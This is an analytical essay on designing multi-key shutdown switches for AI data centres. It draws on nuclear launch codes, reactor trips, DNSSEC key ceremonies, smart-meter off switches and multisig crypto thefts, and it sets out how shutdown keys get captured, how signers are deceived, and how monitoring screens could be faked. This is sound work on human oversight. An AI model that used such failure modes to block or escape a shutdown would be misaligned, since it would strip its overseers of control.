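The president's identity card has gone missing more than once. Knight-Boyle repeats a report that Bill Clinton lost his codes for months and a rumour that Jimmy Carter sent his to the dry cleaner in a suit. The best-documented case is Ronald Reagan's. After a gunman shot him in 1981, hospital staff threw away his clothes with the card inside, and the FBI recovered it from a bin. Reagan was also separated from the aide with the briefcase.

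Because there was only one card, a single emergency removed both the holder and the key. The Clinton story is harder to assess because nobody is said to have noticed the loss for months, yet Knight-Boyle also writes that the National Security Agency reportedly produces a new code every day. If both reports are right, somebody repeatedly failed to check that the president had the current card. A shutdown operator can avoid this by asking each holder to sign a harmless test message every week.

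#### The eight zeros

Bruce Blair, a former Minuteman launch officer, claimed that until 1977 the coded lock on the missiles was no obstacle because crews kept it set to 00000000. When the House Armed Services Committee asked whether this was true, the military denied that a code of eight zeros had ever enabled a Minuteman missile, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014).

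In a rebuttal, Blair (2015) quoted a June 1973 revision of an Air Force manual, which stated that the code switches would be set to 00000000 "under normal conditions". The launch checklist included a step for a crew member to turn the enable switch but none for entering a different code. By March 1978, a new checklist included that step.

He also quoted the Strategic Air Command's declassified history for 1977, which describes a programme to end the launch centres' "independent launch capability" by removing the enabling code from them. Crews would then receive the code only in an authorised launch message.

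These documents strongly support Blair's practical point that crews already had everything they needed to unlock their missiles. The Air Force's denial might still be narrowly accurate if it did not count the zeros as a code, but that would not have made the missiles any safer. Two officers still had to turn their keys, but the lock did not require the agreement of anyone outside the launch centres. An operator who gives all five holders the same default password makes much the same mistake.

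The change came about because the Strategic Air Command wanted to save money by employing fewer crews. This meant more frequent shifts, so it decided to let one officer sleep on duty. That weakened the two-person rule, and the outside code was a technical substitute for the second officer's oversight. Blair says that crews had been sleeping on duty all along, against the rules, and that the Air Force had ignored it.

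#### Sleeping officers and open doors

Allowing naps did not end the violations. The rules require both officers to be awake when the launch centre's blast door is open, because someone might come in. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Leaving the Door Open to More Scrutiny* reports two cases in 2013, at different bases, in which crews deliberately left the door open while one officer slept. The Air Force punished the crew commander and the deputy in both cases. The officers probably saw the door as a formality. Sagan expected this sort of shirking when people rely on other safeguards.

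In July 2008 three officers from Minot fell asleep in a rest area while they had classified launch code devices with them. They lost their certification and some pay, and the Air Force disciplined six more officers, including two squadron commanders, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Having three custodians did not help when the same long shift had tired all of them. That month the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, received a tip that an airman at Minot had taken a launch code device home. In its *POGO Letter to General C. Robert Kehler* (2008), the group later accused the Air Force of misleading the public about the investigation, but the letter does not prove the original allegation.

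Blair obtained a list of nearly 1,500 reportable incidents involving Air Force nuclear weapons between 2009 and 2013. They ranged from broken handling equipment to deliberate breaches of safety rules, so the total is a poor measure of how often anyone came close to capturing a key. But it suggests that written rules are a poor guide to what key holders do every day.

### What an untested and secret system can prove

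No unauthorised launch of a Minuteman has occurred since the missile entered service in 1962. That is reassuring, but if the chance of a launch was constant, sixty-four years without one show with 95% confidence only that it was below about 5% per year. The record also doesn't show which safeguard prevented a launch. If Blair is right, the coded lock provided no protection for some of those years, and there was still no unauthorised launch.

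There is even less evidence for the "always" half of the dilemma. No president has sent a real launch order to these missiles. Crews run simulated launches using test codes and missiles disconnected from their ignition systems. These tests can reveal a faulty cable or a confusing checklist, but not how many officers would turn their keys if they believed the order was real, or how much of the communications network would survive a nuclear attack.

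Governments also keep most of the evidence secret. When a member of the House of Lords asked in 1995 whether Britain's Trident missiles would have coded locks, the minister declined to discuss the details (Hansard, 1995). The public learned of the formal protocol behind the prime minister's letters only in 2008. Gower, who helped manage the British system, wrote about it using only information that was already public. Arceneaux (2021), in *Command and Control in Regional Nuclear Powers*, finds that research on why states choose their command systems remains scarce and that the main theories date from just after the Cold War.

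Most of the publicly known lapses came to light through punishments, leaks or records requests, so while they show how controls can fail, outsiders can't use them to calculate a failure rate.

A data-centre operator can collect the missing evidence by sending a real stop order at an unannounced hour, measuring how long three holders take to sign it, checking that the machines stop, and restarting them in the morning.

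## How civil systems divide the power to stop

Civil systems offer evidence that nuclear command can't, because people actually use them and often publish what happened. Power stations shut down reactors, sometimes by accident. The internet's address system depends on a key that its operator normally uses only when several outsiders have gathered in a secure building, and anyone can watch online. Electricity companies can cut off homes remotely, which resembles switching off a data centre much more than launching a missile does.

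### One operator can stop a reactor

In Westinghouse reactors, a common American design, electrical machinery holds control rods above the core. If the machinery loses power, the rods drop into the core and stop the nuclear reaction, which engineers call a trip. An operator in the control room can trip the reactor alone and needs no secret credential, because guards and locked doors control who gets in. Letting one person act alone is much safer there than on a network, where anyone in the world can try to impersonate the operator.

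Automatic equipment can also trip the reactor. Several sensors measure the same thing, such as the water level in a steam generator, and each sensor and its electronics make up a channel. Under a common rule, the reactor trips when two of four channels show a dangerous reading. Two separate sets of circuits then act on the result, and each opens its own circuit breaker. Opening either breaker is enough to drop the rods, according to Idaho National Laboratory's *Westinghouse (W) Reactor Protection System (RPS)*.

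A missed trip is a failed shutdown, and a spurious trip is a wrongful shutdown. Suppose each channel misses a real danger with probability m and raises a false alarm with probability s, and the channels fail independently.

- Under a 1-of-2 rule, the reactor misses a trip only if both channels miss the danger, which has probability m². A false report from either channel causes a spurious trip, with probability 2s − s².
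- Under a 2-of-3 rule, a missed trip requires at least two channels to miss the danger, with probability 3m² − 2m³. A spurious trip requires at least two false reports, with probability 3s² − 2s³.

If m and s are both 1%, the common rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Missed trip | Spurious trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
| 2 of 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |
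| 2 of 4 | 0.0004% | 0.06% |

Adding a second channel under a 1-of-2 rule makes missed trips a hundred times rarer but doubles the spurious ones. A 2-of-3 rule makes both errors about 34 times rarer than with a single channel. A fourth channel mainly reduces missed trips, but also makes maintenance easier. When technicians take one of three channels out of service, the remaining two must either both agree to trip the reactor, which raises the chance of a missed trip to 2%, or each be able to trip it alone, which raises the chance of a spurious trip to 2%. With four channels, the remaining three can still vote 2 of 3. In a remote shutdown system, a key holder going on holiday has the same effect as taking a channel out of service.

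#### Why a spurious trip matters

An accidental trip loses the power company a lot of electricity, and it can be dangerous because the core still needs cooling after the reaction stops. In February 1983 a group of Westinghouse reactor owners asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to change the rules on testing the trip system and taking parts of it out of service. In the NRC's *Issue 112*, staff expected the changes to make the system slightly less available but to reduce accidental trips. They expected more core melts from failures to trip and fewer from accidental trips. The NRC accepted the proposal with limitations, so even for reactors it did not treat every extra chance to stop as an improvement.

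#### Both breakers fail at Salem

That same month, on 25 February, low water in a steam generator at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey set off an automatic trip, but neither breaker opened. The operators tripped the reactor by hand 25 seconds later. Investigators then found that both breakers had also failed on 22 February, according to What is Nuclear's *The 1983 Salem ATWS Event*. The operators hadn't known, presumably because the reactor had stopped anyway.

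If each breaker failed independently once in a thousand attempts, both would fail together once in a million. Two double failures in a row would have a one-in-a-trillion chance, so the breakers clearly shared a weakness. Even if only a tenth of breaker failures had a cause that disabled both, a double failure would happen about once in ten thousand attempts, a hundred times as often as if all failures were independent. After Salem, the NRC acknowledged that the industry's estimates of the chance of failing to trip were substantially uncertain.

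More channels would not have helped, because the fault was in the breakers. The operators succeeded because they had another way to trigger the stop. An engineer at the power supply would give the data centre another way too.

The sensors can share weaknesses too. The NRC's *Issue 115* notes that every sensor channel relies on the same kind of comparator, the part that checks a reading against its limit. It describes two protections: measuring different quantities and giving each breaker two different trip coils. A shutdown system could copy the first by giving one key holder network records and another the data centre's power readings.

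The reactor industry does have data on these failures. Idaho National Laboratory's study *Westinghouse Reactor Protection System* covers about 15,000 events from 1984 to 1995 and counts both independent and common-cause failures. It uses records of trips and tests to estimate how often the parts had to work.

#### Restarting takes longer

After Salem, the NRC's *Generic Letter 83-28* told plant owners to make sure they fully understood the cause of any unscheduled shutdown, and how the safety equipment had responded, before restarting the reactor. According to an NRC evaluation, Salem's senior shift supervisor has to file a report before requesting authorisation to restart. The Commission also examined the failures at Salem itself before allowing the plant to restart.

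One person can therefore stop a reactor in seconds, but restarting it requires a written explanation and someone else's approval. This review helps prevent a hasty restart and can also reveal faults. If Salem's staff had done such a review after the stop on 22 February, they might have found the faulty breakers before they needed them again. A shutdown can succeed even when a safeguard has failed, so the data centre's operator should check after every shutdown which holders responded and which orders arrived.

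### The key at the top of the internet

The domain name system (DNS) is a hierarchy of directories that turns names such as web addresses into the numbers computers use. Someone who could forge its answers could send a bank's customers to a fake site. A security extension called DNSSEC lets computers check signatures on the answers. The checks lead up to the root zone, the directory at the top, and depend on a single private key, the root key signing key. ICANN, the organisation that coordinates internet names, manages this key through an affiliate that performs a set of functions called IANA.

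The arrangement works like a dead man's switch, although nobody designed it to stop the internet. The signatures expire, so staff and outside officers meet about every three months for a "key ceremony" to make new ones. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) limits a signature's validity to 21 days and normally requires its expiry date to be no more than 180 days ahead. If the ceremonies stopped, computers that check signatures would eventually reject genuine answers. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) warned that missing one ceremony would cause DNS failures worldwide within about three months.

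#### Twenty-one outsiders

The key is kept in secure hardware at two sites, El Segundo in California and Culpeper in Virginia. IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives* lists the 21 people who help control it: seven cryptographic officers for each site and seven recovery key share holders. They come from countries as far apart as Chile, Zimbabwe and Sri Lanka, and none may be directly affiliated with ICANN, its affiliate or Verisign, the company that maintains the root zone. Another 12 people are ready to replace them.

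Each officer has a metal key to a deposit box at the site, according to IANA's *Criteria for Trusted Community Representatives*. The box contains a smart card, and three of the seven cards activate the hardware. The policy sets the same PIN for every card and prints it, so protection comes from the locked boxes, the secure building and the witnesses, not the PIN. Three dishonest officers would still have to get into the building, and dishonest staff would have to break open boxes without anyone noticing.

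The recovery holders keep their cards themselves. If all the hardware fails, five of the seven can decrypt a backup of the key, which is also stored at the two sites. ICANN says it disperses the roles to reduce the risk of collusion, but that doesn't explain why recovery needs five people and routine use only three.

The binomial formula suggests why recovery cards have a higher threshold. Assume again that each holder is available 90% of the time and that an attacker has a 2% chance per year of capturing each card. A three-of-seven quorum would be unavailable about 0.02% of the time, and a five-of-seven quorum about 2.6%. But an attacker would be about 4,000 times less likely to capture five cards than three. The higher threshold suits recovery cards because they are scattered around the world without a guarded building to protect them, and people may never need them.

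Each recovery holder must prove once a year that they still have the card, so that losses don't go unnoticed. IANA also requires a written procedure for the permanent loss of two or more shares. If two were lost, all five remaining holders would have to take part in a recovery.

#### A jammed safe

Staff had scheduled the fortieth ceremony for 12 February 2020 in El Segundo, but during maintenance the day before, they could not open one of the safes. Kim Davies, who heads IANA, announced the delay in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020). He noted that IANA had a complete replica site in Virginia. That site had its own seven officers, so the people due in California could not open the boxes there.

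A locksmith eventually drilled out the safe's lock, The Register (2020) reported. Staff had hoped to finish on 14 February, but the work continued into the next day, and *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC* (Davies, 2020) set a new time about three days after the original. The delay did no harm because the existing signatures had not expired. A stop-on-command switch with the same fault could have been useless in an emergency, even with all seven officers present.

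#### The pandemic makes seven holders into three

The next ceremony was due in Culpeper on 23 April 2020, when governments were restricting travel because of COVID-19. Choosing officers from many countries had protected the key against collusion, but it also meant that closed borders could prevent a ceremony. Only three of the site's seven officers were based in the United States, and one of them could not attend on the planned date. The ceremony needed three officers, so in effect all three US-based officers had to attend. If each had a 90% chance of attending on some other date, the ceremony would have had a 27% chance of failing, compared with 0.02% if all seven officers had the same chance of attending.

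ICANN's board approved a series of options. The staff could hold the ceremony as planned, move the date so that the three American officers could attend, or use only people in the Los Angeles area. If all of these failed, ICANN would stop signing the root zone and ask network operators everywhere to switch off their signature checks. ICANN considered this last option very unlikely and thought it might fatally damage trust in DNSSEC.

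ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* describes how the outside officers sent their keys to different staff members near Los Angeles and took part by video. Only seven people were in the building, and the public could watch online. The number of cards needed to activate the key stayed the same, but one organisation's employees now had physical control of all of them. Meeting a threshold therefore doesn't show that the people holding the keys are still independent of one another.

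When staff first proposed using the officers' credentials in their absence, Sergey Myasoedov (2020) objected on a mailing list that it would "shatter confidence" in the arrangement. ICANN also listed lost trust as a risk and relied on an outside auditor and the live broadcast to limit it. The arrangement continued, and 14 of the 21 current holders have taken up their roles since 2022.

IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Continuity Procedure* (2025) still lets staff drill open the boxes if the officers are unavailable and the signatures are about to expire. The staff must film the drilling and record what they did. The outside officers therefore can't veto a signature indefinitely, but they do make secret misuse difficult. That may be enough when the main worry is that an insider will abuse the key and hide it.

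The staff also made nine months of signatures in April instead of the usual three. ICANN kept the extra ones and released them on the normal schedule. At a data centre with a dead man's switch, holders could similarly sign 12 weekly permits at once, and a custodian could release one each week. Holders could then be absent for up to three months without causing a shutdown. But the custodian would gain the power to stop the data centre by withholding a permit, and anyone who stole the unreleased permits could keep it running.

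#### Changing the key

On 11 October 2026 the root zone began using a new key, its third since 2010. IANA's *Trust Anchors and Rollovers* gives three years as the ideal interval between changes, but the previous key had been in use for eight years. ICANN attributes the delay to the pandemic and then to new hardware that required a new key. In 2023 IANA also generated a key that it later abandoned.

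The change took so long partly because computers everywhere first had to receive the new public key. IANA published it in January 2025, 21 months before putting it to use. By the time of the switch, more than 95% of the systems that report whether they accept the new key had done so. The old key remains valid until January 2027, when IANA plans to revoke it.

An emergency change would be much harder. IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Emergency KSK Rollover Plan* (2025) describes an ability to restore essential operations, including creating a new key, within 48 hours. But computers that update automatically trust a new key only after it has been visible to them for 30 days. IANA therefore publishes the next key long before it is due, so that it is already trusted if the current one leaks. The data centre's operator could likewise load the public halves of some spare keys into the power controller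 now and lock the private halves in a vault.

The root key is well protected against collusion, but its procedures are far too slow for an emergency stop. The policy requires staff to be able to arrange a ceremony at 30 days' notice. Three officers have to fly to California for it, which works for renewing a signature that lasts for weeks but not for stopping a data centre the same night.

### The off switch in the electricity meter

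A smart meter measures electricity use every half-hour or so and reports it to the energy company. Many also have a switch that lets the company cut off the supply remotely, mainly to move customers who don't pay their bills onto a prepayment tariff without a home visit. *Who controls the off switch?*, a 2010 paper by Ross Anderson and Shailendra Fuloria, warned that these switches would let an attacker black out a country without attacking a power station.

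In Anderson and Fuloria's worst case, an attacker takes over the central control system, cuts off tens of millions of homes and locks the companies out of the meters. Electricians would then have to restore the supply house by house, and replacing the meters would take years. The attack was hypothetical, but Italy's main utility had already installed more than 30 million meters, and Britain planned to replace 47 million, according to Light Blue Touchpaper, the Cambridge security group's blog.

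In their example design, each energy company has one private key that controls its customers' meters. The threshold to cut someone off is therefore 1 of 1, and the same key can turn the supply back on. Each key covers millions of customers, so a single leak could lead to millions being wrongly cut off, and the company that lost the key might be unable to reconnect them.

#### A way back that attackers can't use

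Britain had six large energy companies at the time. Anderson and Fuloria first consider storing all six companies' public keys in every meter. If one company's key leaked, its customers could switch to another company, which would take over their meters. The risk of losing customers would give each company a reason to guard its key. But a thief who stole any one of the six keys could take over every meter in the country.

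The paper suggests that taking over a meter should require two companies, or one company and the regulator. If each key has the 2% annual chance of capture used earlier, an attacker has an 11% chance each year of getting at least one of six company keys, a 0.6% chance of getting at least two, and a 0.2% chance of getting a company's key and the regulator's. These figures assume independent failures, but the paper notes that one forged certificate from a meter manufacturer might compromise all the companies at once.

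The regulator's equipment could also limit takeovers to a few thousand a day in normal times. That would slow an attacker, but it would also slow recovery. At 5,000 a day, moving four million customers away from a compromised company would take 800 days. The regulator would need a way to lift the limit in an emergency, and an attacker would try to use it.

Anderson and Fuloria's main proposal is to give the manufacturer two keys for each meter. The manufacturer would use one to approve the energy companies' keys and software updates, and the other would be a backup to replace it after a leak. The backup might be kept in a bank vault, and the regulator would have to apply to a court to use it. This would make recovery possible without letting any energy company take over its rivals' meters, but homes could stay without power while a judge considered the application.

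Incentives matter as well as cryptography. One idea was to let any three energy companies admit a new competitor by signing its key, but Anderson and Fuloria expected the companies to delay. They also doubted that a regulator would want control as much if it came with legal liability. An operator who gives shutdown keys to outside organisations could likewise find them slow to act, or less willing to hold the keys if doing so made them liable.

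#### Making the switch less dangerous

Some of the paper's best ideas don't involve extra keyholders. A meter could warn customers and wait 14 days before moving them to prepayment, so a mass attack would become obvious before anyone lost power. A reserve button could give a household about 20 more kilowatt-hours, which might last a British home a couple of days. But the paper rejects an emergency "on" switch for everyone because some customers would use it to steal electricity.

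During a shortage, a company could raise the price tenfold for two hours instead of disconnecting people. Homes with batteries would switch to them, and a household that needed the grid could pay for it. An attacker would then be far less able to disconnect people. The equivalent for AI would be to slow a service down or remove its access to tools, which might contain some problems without cutting off a hospital that depends on it.

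Anderson and Fuloria also saw some value in having many different systems. If six companies each used three makes of meter, there would be eighteen systems, and one error or attack might not affect them all. A single national standard would be easier to inspect but would also give every meter the same flaws.

### Different thresholds for stopping and restarting

Other fields have rules similar to the reactor's, which lets one person stop it but requires more to restart it. *Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) collects examples for AI governance. Before a rocket launch, each station answers in turn, and a single "no-go" holds the launch. At Toyota, any worker can pull a cord to stop the production line. Stock exchanges halt trading when prices reach a level fixed in advance, so nobody has to decide during a panic.

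| System | Who can stop it | Who can start it or keep it running |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear reactor | One operator, or commonly two of four sensor channels | A supervisor who reports on the shutdown, plus someone who authorises the restart |
| Rocket launch | Any one station | All the stations together |
| Root zone key | Nobody has the job of stopping it, but signatures lapse without ceremonies | Three of seven officers, about four times a year |
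| Smart meters in Anderson and Fuloria's example | One energy company | The same energy company |

Few people are needed to order a stop when stopping late is dangerous and others can reverse the decision. A postponed rocket launch can usually go ahead another day. A reactor trip is expensive, but it costs much less than a core melt. Minuteman crews fit this pattern only partly, because one centre can inhibit a launch but several others can override that centre.

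The other two systems don't fit this pattern. Nobody benefits when the root key's signatures lapse, so the officers' threshold exists to prevent misuse, not to make stopping easier. Meters arguably need the reverse of the reactor's rule, so that cutting off a million homes takes several people but restoring their power is quick. These examples are also too few, and too deliberately chosen, to show that one arrangement causes fewer accidents than another.

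An AI data centre could belong in either group. Stopping an experimental training run is like holding a rocket on the launch pad, so one holder might reasonably do it alone. If the same building also hosts hospital records, stopping that service is more like cutting off supply to homes. The operator could require one holder to stop the training run and three to stop the hospital service, provided that the two use separate equipment.

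#### How high the restart threshold can go

Services that hold money on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers, sometimes separate the power to pause the program from the power to change it. Customers can't make withdrawals during a pause, but someone who rewrites the program may be able to take their money. A pause is also urgent once money starts to disappear, while changes to the program can usually wait for more people to check them.

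The same reasoning suggests letting any two of the data centre's five holders stop it but requiring more to restart it. A high restart threshold has a drawback, however. Write a for the number of keys needed to stop and b for the number needed to restart. A thief who takes a keys can stop the system, and the rightful holders have n − a keys left. They can restart it only if n − a is at least b, which means

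a + b ≤ n

With five holders and a stopping threshold of two, the restart threshold should therefore be at most three. The table uses the earlier assumptions of 90% availability and a 2% annual chance of capture.

| Keys needed to restart | Holders too few at the first attempt | Attacker able to force a restart, per year | Restart possible after a thief takes two keys? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 0.046% | 0.38% | Yes |
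| 3 of 5 | 0.86% | 0.008% | Yes, if all three remaining holders sign |
| 4 of 5 | 8.1% | 0.00008% | No |

Having too few key holders available to restart the system is less serious than having too few to stop it, because the holders can try again the next day. If their availability on the two days were independent, the chance of failing on both under a 4-of-5 rule would be 0.7%. If keys were stolen, however, the operator would have to replace them before the holders could try again.

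A stop could instead expire after a day unless a third holder confirmed it. That would limit the damage from two stolen keys, as long as the thief couldn't keep ordering new stops. But it would be a poor choice for a dangerous AI system, because an attacker could get the system running again by keeping the other holders away for a day.

Even with a restart threshold of three, a thief with two keys could stop the data centre again as soon as it restarted. The controller could suspend the keys used to order a stop until somebody had reviewed it, much as a reactor stays off until its staff understand why it tripped. But a suspension that felt like a punishment would discourage honest holders. Rosenbacke and colleagues stress that at Toyota nobody may punish a worker for pulling the cord. A holder who expects to lose her job over a false alarm will look for a colleague to share the blame, so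 a 1-of-5 rule will work more like a 2-of-5 rule.

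## Incidents in which keys were captured, lost or misused

A threshold can also be lower in practice than on paper, because one attack may compromise several keys at once. The earlier calculation used an invented figure of 1% per year for the chance of such an attack. Real incidents don't provide a better figure, but they help identify where several keys are likely to share a weakness.

Hardly any well-documented incidents involve shutdown systems. Few systems have shutdown keys that several people must use together, the holders rarely use them, and an operator who lost control of a key would have little reason to announce it. The closest comparison is with cryptocurrency firms, which routinely use multisignatures to guard hundreds of millions of dollars. Like the data centre's power controller, the program that guards the money acts only when enough keyholders have signed. Large thefts are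 also hard to hide, since anyone can read the blockchain.

### Nominal and effective thresholds

The nominal threshold is the number of keys, k, that the rule requires. The effective threshold is the smallest number of separate obstacles that an attacker has to overcome to get k different keys. An obstacle might be a person to deceive or a company's network to break into, and overcoming it gives the attacker one or more keys.

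Suppose one IT department manages the phones of three of the data centre's five key holders. The nominal threshold is three keys, but an attacker who breaks into that department gets all three, so the effective threshold is one break-in. The same method gives the effective threshold for blocking a shutdown, which takes n − k + 1 of the n keys instead of k.

| Incident | Nominal threshold | Keys captured or lost | Common cause | Damage | Effective threshold |
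|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ronin, 2022 | 5 of 9 | 5 captured | One company held four keys and could still sign for a fifth holder | About $625 million stolen | 1 |
| Radiant Capital, 2024 | 3 of 11 | At least 3 captured | The same false message, carrying malware | $50–53 million stolen | 1 to 3 |
| Bybit, 2025 | 3 signatures | No key copied, but 3 holders deceived | One supplier's website showed the holders a false request | About $1.5 billion stolen | 1 |
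| Drift, 2026 | 2 of 5 | No key copied, but 2 holders deceived | Misleading requests, and approvals that did not expire | $280–285 million stolen | 1 or 2 |
| Cryptologists' election, 2025 | 3 of 3 | 1 lost | None, since one loss was enough | Election annulled | 1 to block |

The last column is a judgement based on published accounts, and the ranges reflect uncertainty about whether one deception worked on everybody.

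### Five keys within one company's reach

The company Sky Mavis runs the Ronin blockchain for its game Axie Infinity. Players moved money in and out through a "bridge". Nine computers called validators checked each transfer, and five of their signatures were enough to approve a withdrawal. In March 2022 an attacker forged two withdrawals and took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a digital dollar, according to Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022). The total was worth $625 million, according to Blockworks' *Axie Infinity Developers ‘Made Some Trade-offs’ That Enabled $625M Ronin Breach*.

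The attack began when a Sky Mavis employee fell for a personalised phishing message. Ronin's *Back to Building* (2022) explains that the attacker used the employee's access to get into the company's network and from there into its four validators. The attacker still needed one more signature.

The fifth came from a permission that everyone seems to have forgotten. In November 2021 Sky Mavis was struggling with a rush of users, so the Axie DAO, a separate organisation that ran its own validator, allowed Sky Mavis to sign on its behalf. The arrangement ended in December, but nobody withdrew the permission, and the attacker used it three months later.

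The attacker therefore obtained all five keys through one company's network. If somebody had withdrawn the permission on time, the attacker would have had to compromise another validator as well, and the effective threshold would have been two, still far below five. A holder at the data centre who lets a colleague sign for her during a holiday creates the same weakness, and it lasts until somebody remembers to cancel the arrangement.

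Ronin blamed the small number of validators. It planned to have 21 within three months and eventually more than 100. But nine would have been enough if nine unconnected organisations had run them. The protection from adding validators depends on how many of the new ones belong to outsiders. If one company ran 11 of 21 validators under a bare-majority rule, an attacker would again need to break into only one network.

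#### From five signatures to eight

After the theft, Ronin raised the threshold from 5 of 9 validators to 8 of 9. This made sense as an emergency measure, because the attacker already controlled five validators and Sky Mavis needed a few days to replace its own. Sky Mavis had originally chosen five because some validators kept falling behind the others and could not sign, and a permanent threshold of eight would have brought that problem back.

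If each validator is available 90% of the time, too few can sign 0.089% of the time under a 5-of-9 rule and 22.5% of the time under an 8-of-9 rule. People can tolerate a delayed withdrawal, but a shutdown system that fails more than one time in five is not much use. An 8-of-9 rule also lets any two validators block an order, so a company with four validators would gain a veto, as would an attacker who broke into it.

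Nobody at Ronin noticed the theft for six days. The company had no proper system for tracking large withdrawals, and it found out only when a user complained that he could not withdraw 5,000 ether. It then halted the bridge. A wrongful shutdown of a data centre would be obvious within seconds, but captured keys that an attacker has not yet used can stay hidden there for as long as they did at Ronin.

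Recovery took much longer than the attack. Ronin first hoped to reopen the bridge by the end of April, but redesigned it, had it audited several times and reopened it on 28 June. A data centre operator would face a similar wait if an attacker held enough shutdown keys to stop the data centre at will. The operator could restart it only by disconnecting the switch, and would then be running it with no remote shutdown until new keys were ready.

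### Signing what a false display shows

Radiant Capital, a cryptocurrency lending platform, had separated its key holders more carefully than Ronin. Any three of eleven could approve an important change. They lived in different places and used hardware wallets, small devices that keep a private key off the computer. The Record's *Crypto platform Radiant Capital says $50 million in digital coins stolen* reports that Radiant said this made a coordinated physical attack less likely. The attack in October 2024 came over the internet, so the distance between the holders did not help.

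A month earlier, somebody posing as a former contractor had sent Radiant's engineers a document containing malware, which infected the computers of at least three key holders. From then on, their screens could display ordinary requests while their hardware wallets signed different ones. Radiant's staff followed their usual procedures, including simulating each transaction, and found nothing wrong, according to The Record's *North Korean hackers behind $50 million crypto heist of Radiant Capital*. The only warning signs were small glitches and error messages. The security firm Halborn, which puts the loss at $53 million, notes that transactions sometimes failed anyway, so nobody saw these errors as a reason to stop. Holders of shutdown keys should notice such errors more easily because they rarely sign anything, and any unexplained failure deserves a phone call.

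Halborn also criticises the 3-of-11 rule itself, because it gave the attacker eleven people to try and only three attempts had to work. Radiant thought the attacker had probably targeted more than the three devices. The binomial formula supports Halborn's argument. Suppose each holder has a 20% chance of opening the document, which is about the rate at which people who had recently clicked on one phishing email fell for another in the earlier trials. An attacker then captures at least three keys 38% of the time with eleven holders, compared with 5.8% with five.

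Raising the threshold to 6 of 11 would have cut the figure to 1.2%, if the holders' mistakes were independent. With each holder available 90% of the time, Radiant would have had too few holders to act only 0.03% of the time. A group that large can therefore use a much higher threshold than three.

#### Three signatures and one supplier

In February 2025, attackers robbed the exchange Bybit without infecting the key holders' computers. Bybit kept much of its ether in a wallet that required at least three signatures. The holders managed this wallet through the website of a supplier called Safe{Wallet}. *In-Depth Technical Analysis of the Bybit Hack* (Rivas, Santos and Sanz, 2025) explains that the attackers got into the computer of one of the supplier's developers and altered the website so that it misled Bybit's holders but worked normally for everybody else.

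Three people who held keys to a cryptocurrency wallet thought they were approving a routine internal transfer, but the request they signed gave control of the wallet to attackers, who emptied it. The FBI (2025) put the loss at about $1.5 billion and held North Korea responsible. All three signatures were genuine, and every key stayed with its rightful holder. Because the holders all relied on the same source of information, compromising that source was enough to obtain all three signatures.

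Bybit's chief executive, Ben Zhou, signed last. According to the security firm CertiK, he said afterwards that the website's address and the details on the site had looked correct, but that he had not checked the details on his hardware wallet before signing. Rivas and colleagues are not sure that one careful person would have prevented the theft. The wallet's small screen would have shown the altered request as strings of characters that few people can interpret, and Bybit had previously approved a similar, legitimate request.

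Extra signers help only if they have some chance of noticing the deception. If each had an independent 20% chance, three signers would all approve the false request 51% of the time, and five would do so 33% of the time. If the signers can't read the request, they will all approve it, however many there are. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a holder who becomes suspicious also has to warn the others, because if he only declines to sign, three of the other four can still approve the request.

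Rivas and colleagues think Bybit used a wallet with far more functions than it needed. A simpler one, limited to ordinary transfers, could have shown each request in plain words. This is encouraging for shutdown systems, because a stop order is much simpler than a financial transaction. The power controller might accept only four or five commands, and a separate signing device could display "stop building 2 now" without relying on a website. Rivas and colleagues also suggest automatically checking each request against fixed rules. In Bybit's case, the supplier's server had apparently accepted signatures that did not match the displayed request, and the supplier has since added a test for this.

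A trustworthy signing device protects the wording of a stop order, but not the information holders use to decide whether to sign it. If somebody tampers with the data centre's monitoring screens, all five holders may see signs of an attack that isn't happening, read the order correctly and sign it. Such tampering could also hide a real emergency, unless the holders have separate sources of information.

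The first explanations of the Bybit theft were wrong, or at least incomplete. Four days afterwards, Trail of Bits' *How Threat Modeling Could Have Prevented the $1.5B Bybit Hack* (2025) said that the attackers had compromised the signers' own devices, as in the thefts from Radiant and another exchange, WazirX. Bybit's forensic investigators later traced the problem to the supplier. If Bybit had only replaced its key holders' computers, the attackers could have compromised the next request in the same way. An operator who suspects that keys have been compromised should look for causes outside the organisation before declaring the new keys safe.

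### Approvals that do not expire

Drift, a trading platform on the Solana blockchain, had a five-member Security Council. Any two members could together change how the platform worked. On 1 April 2026 attackers took over the council's powers and stole about $280 million, according to a company statement in Bloomberg's *A $280 Million Crypto Hack Exposes a Human Weak Link in DeFi* (2026).

BlockSec, a blockchain security firm, found that the attackers had used phishing or misleading requests to get two members to sign the necessary instructions in advance. The attackers kept the signed instructions until they were ready to use them. The research firm Four Pillars agrees that the signatures were genuine, and adds that no key had leaked and the program had no bug. It is unclear from the early accounts whether one request deceived both members or each needed a different one, so the effective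 threshold could be one or two.

The attackers could wait because the instructions used "durable nonces", which keep a signature valid until someone uses it. The nonce in the AI chip design described earlier does the opposite by tying each signature to a single new request. This difference matters a lot against a patient attacker. Suppose he tries to deceive each of five holders once a month, with a 5% chance of success each time. The table shows his chance of having enough signatures at some point within six months.

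| Rule | Approvals expire before the next month | Approvals never expire |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 13% | 40% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.7% | 12% |

A 3-of-5 rule with permanent approvals is hardly any safer than a 2-of-5 rule with approvals that expire. Expiry inconveniences the holders very little as long as they can all sign in time. The calculation ignores the chance that a deceived holder realises what has happened and warns the others, which becomes more likely as months pass.

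Halborn reports that a few days before the attack, Drift's council had moved to its 2-of-5 rule and abolished the waiting period between approving a change and carrying it out. That period might have given the other three members time to notice the takeover and reverse it. Without it, the attackers used their new powers immediately and made 31 withdrawals in 12 minutes, which Halborn estimates totaled $285 million.

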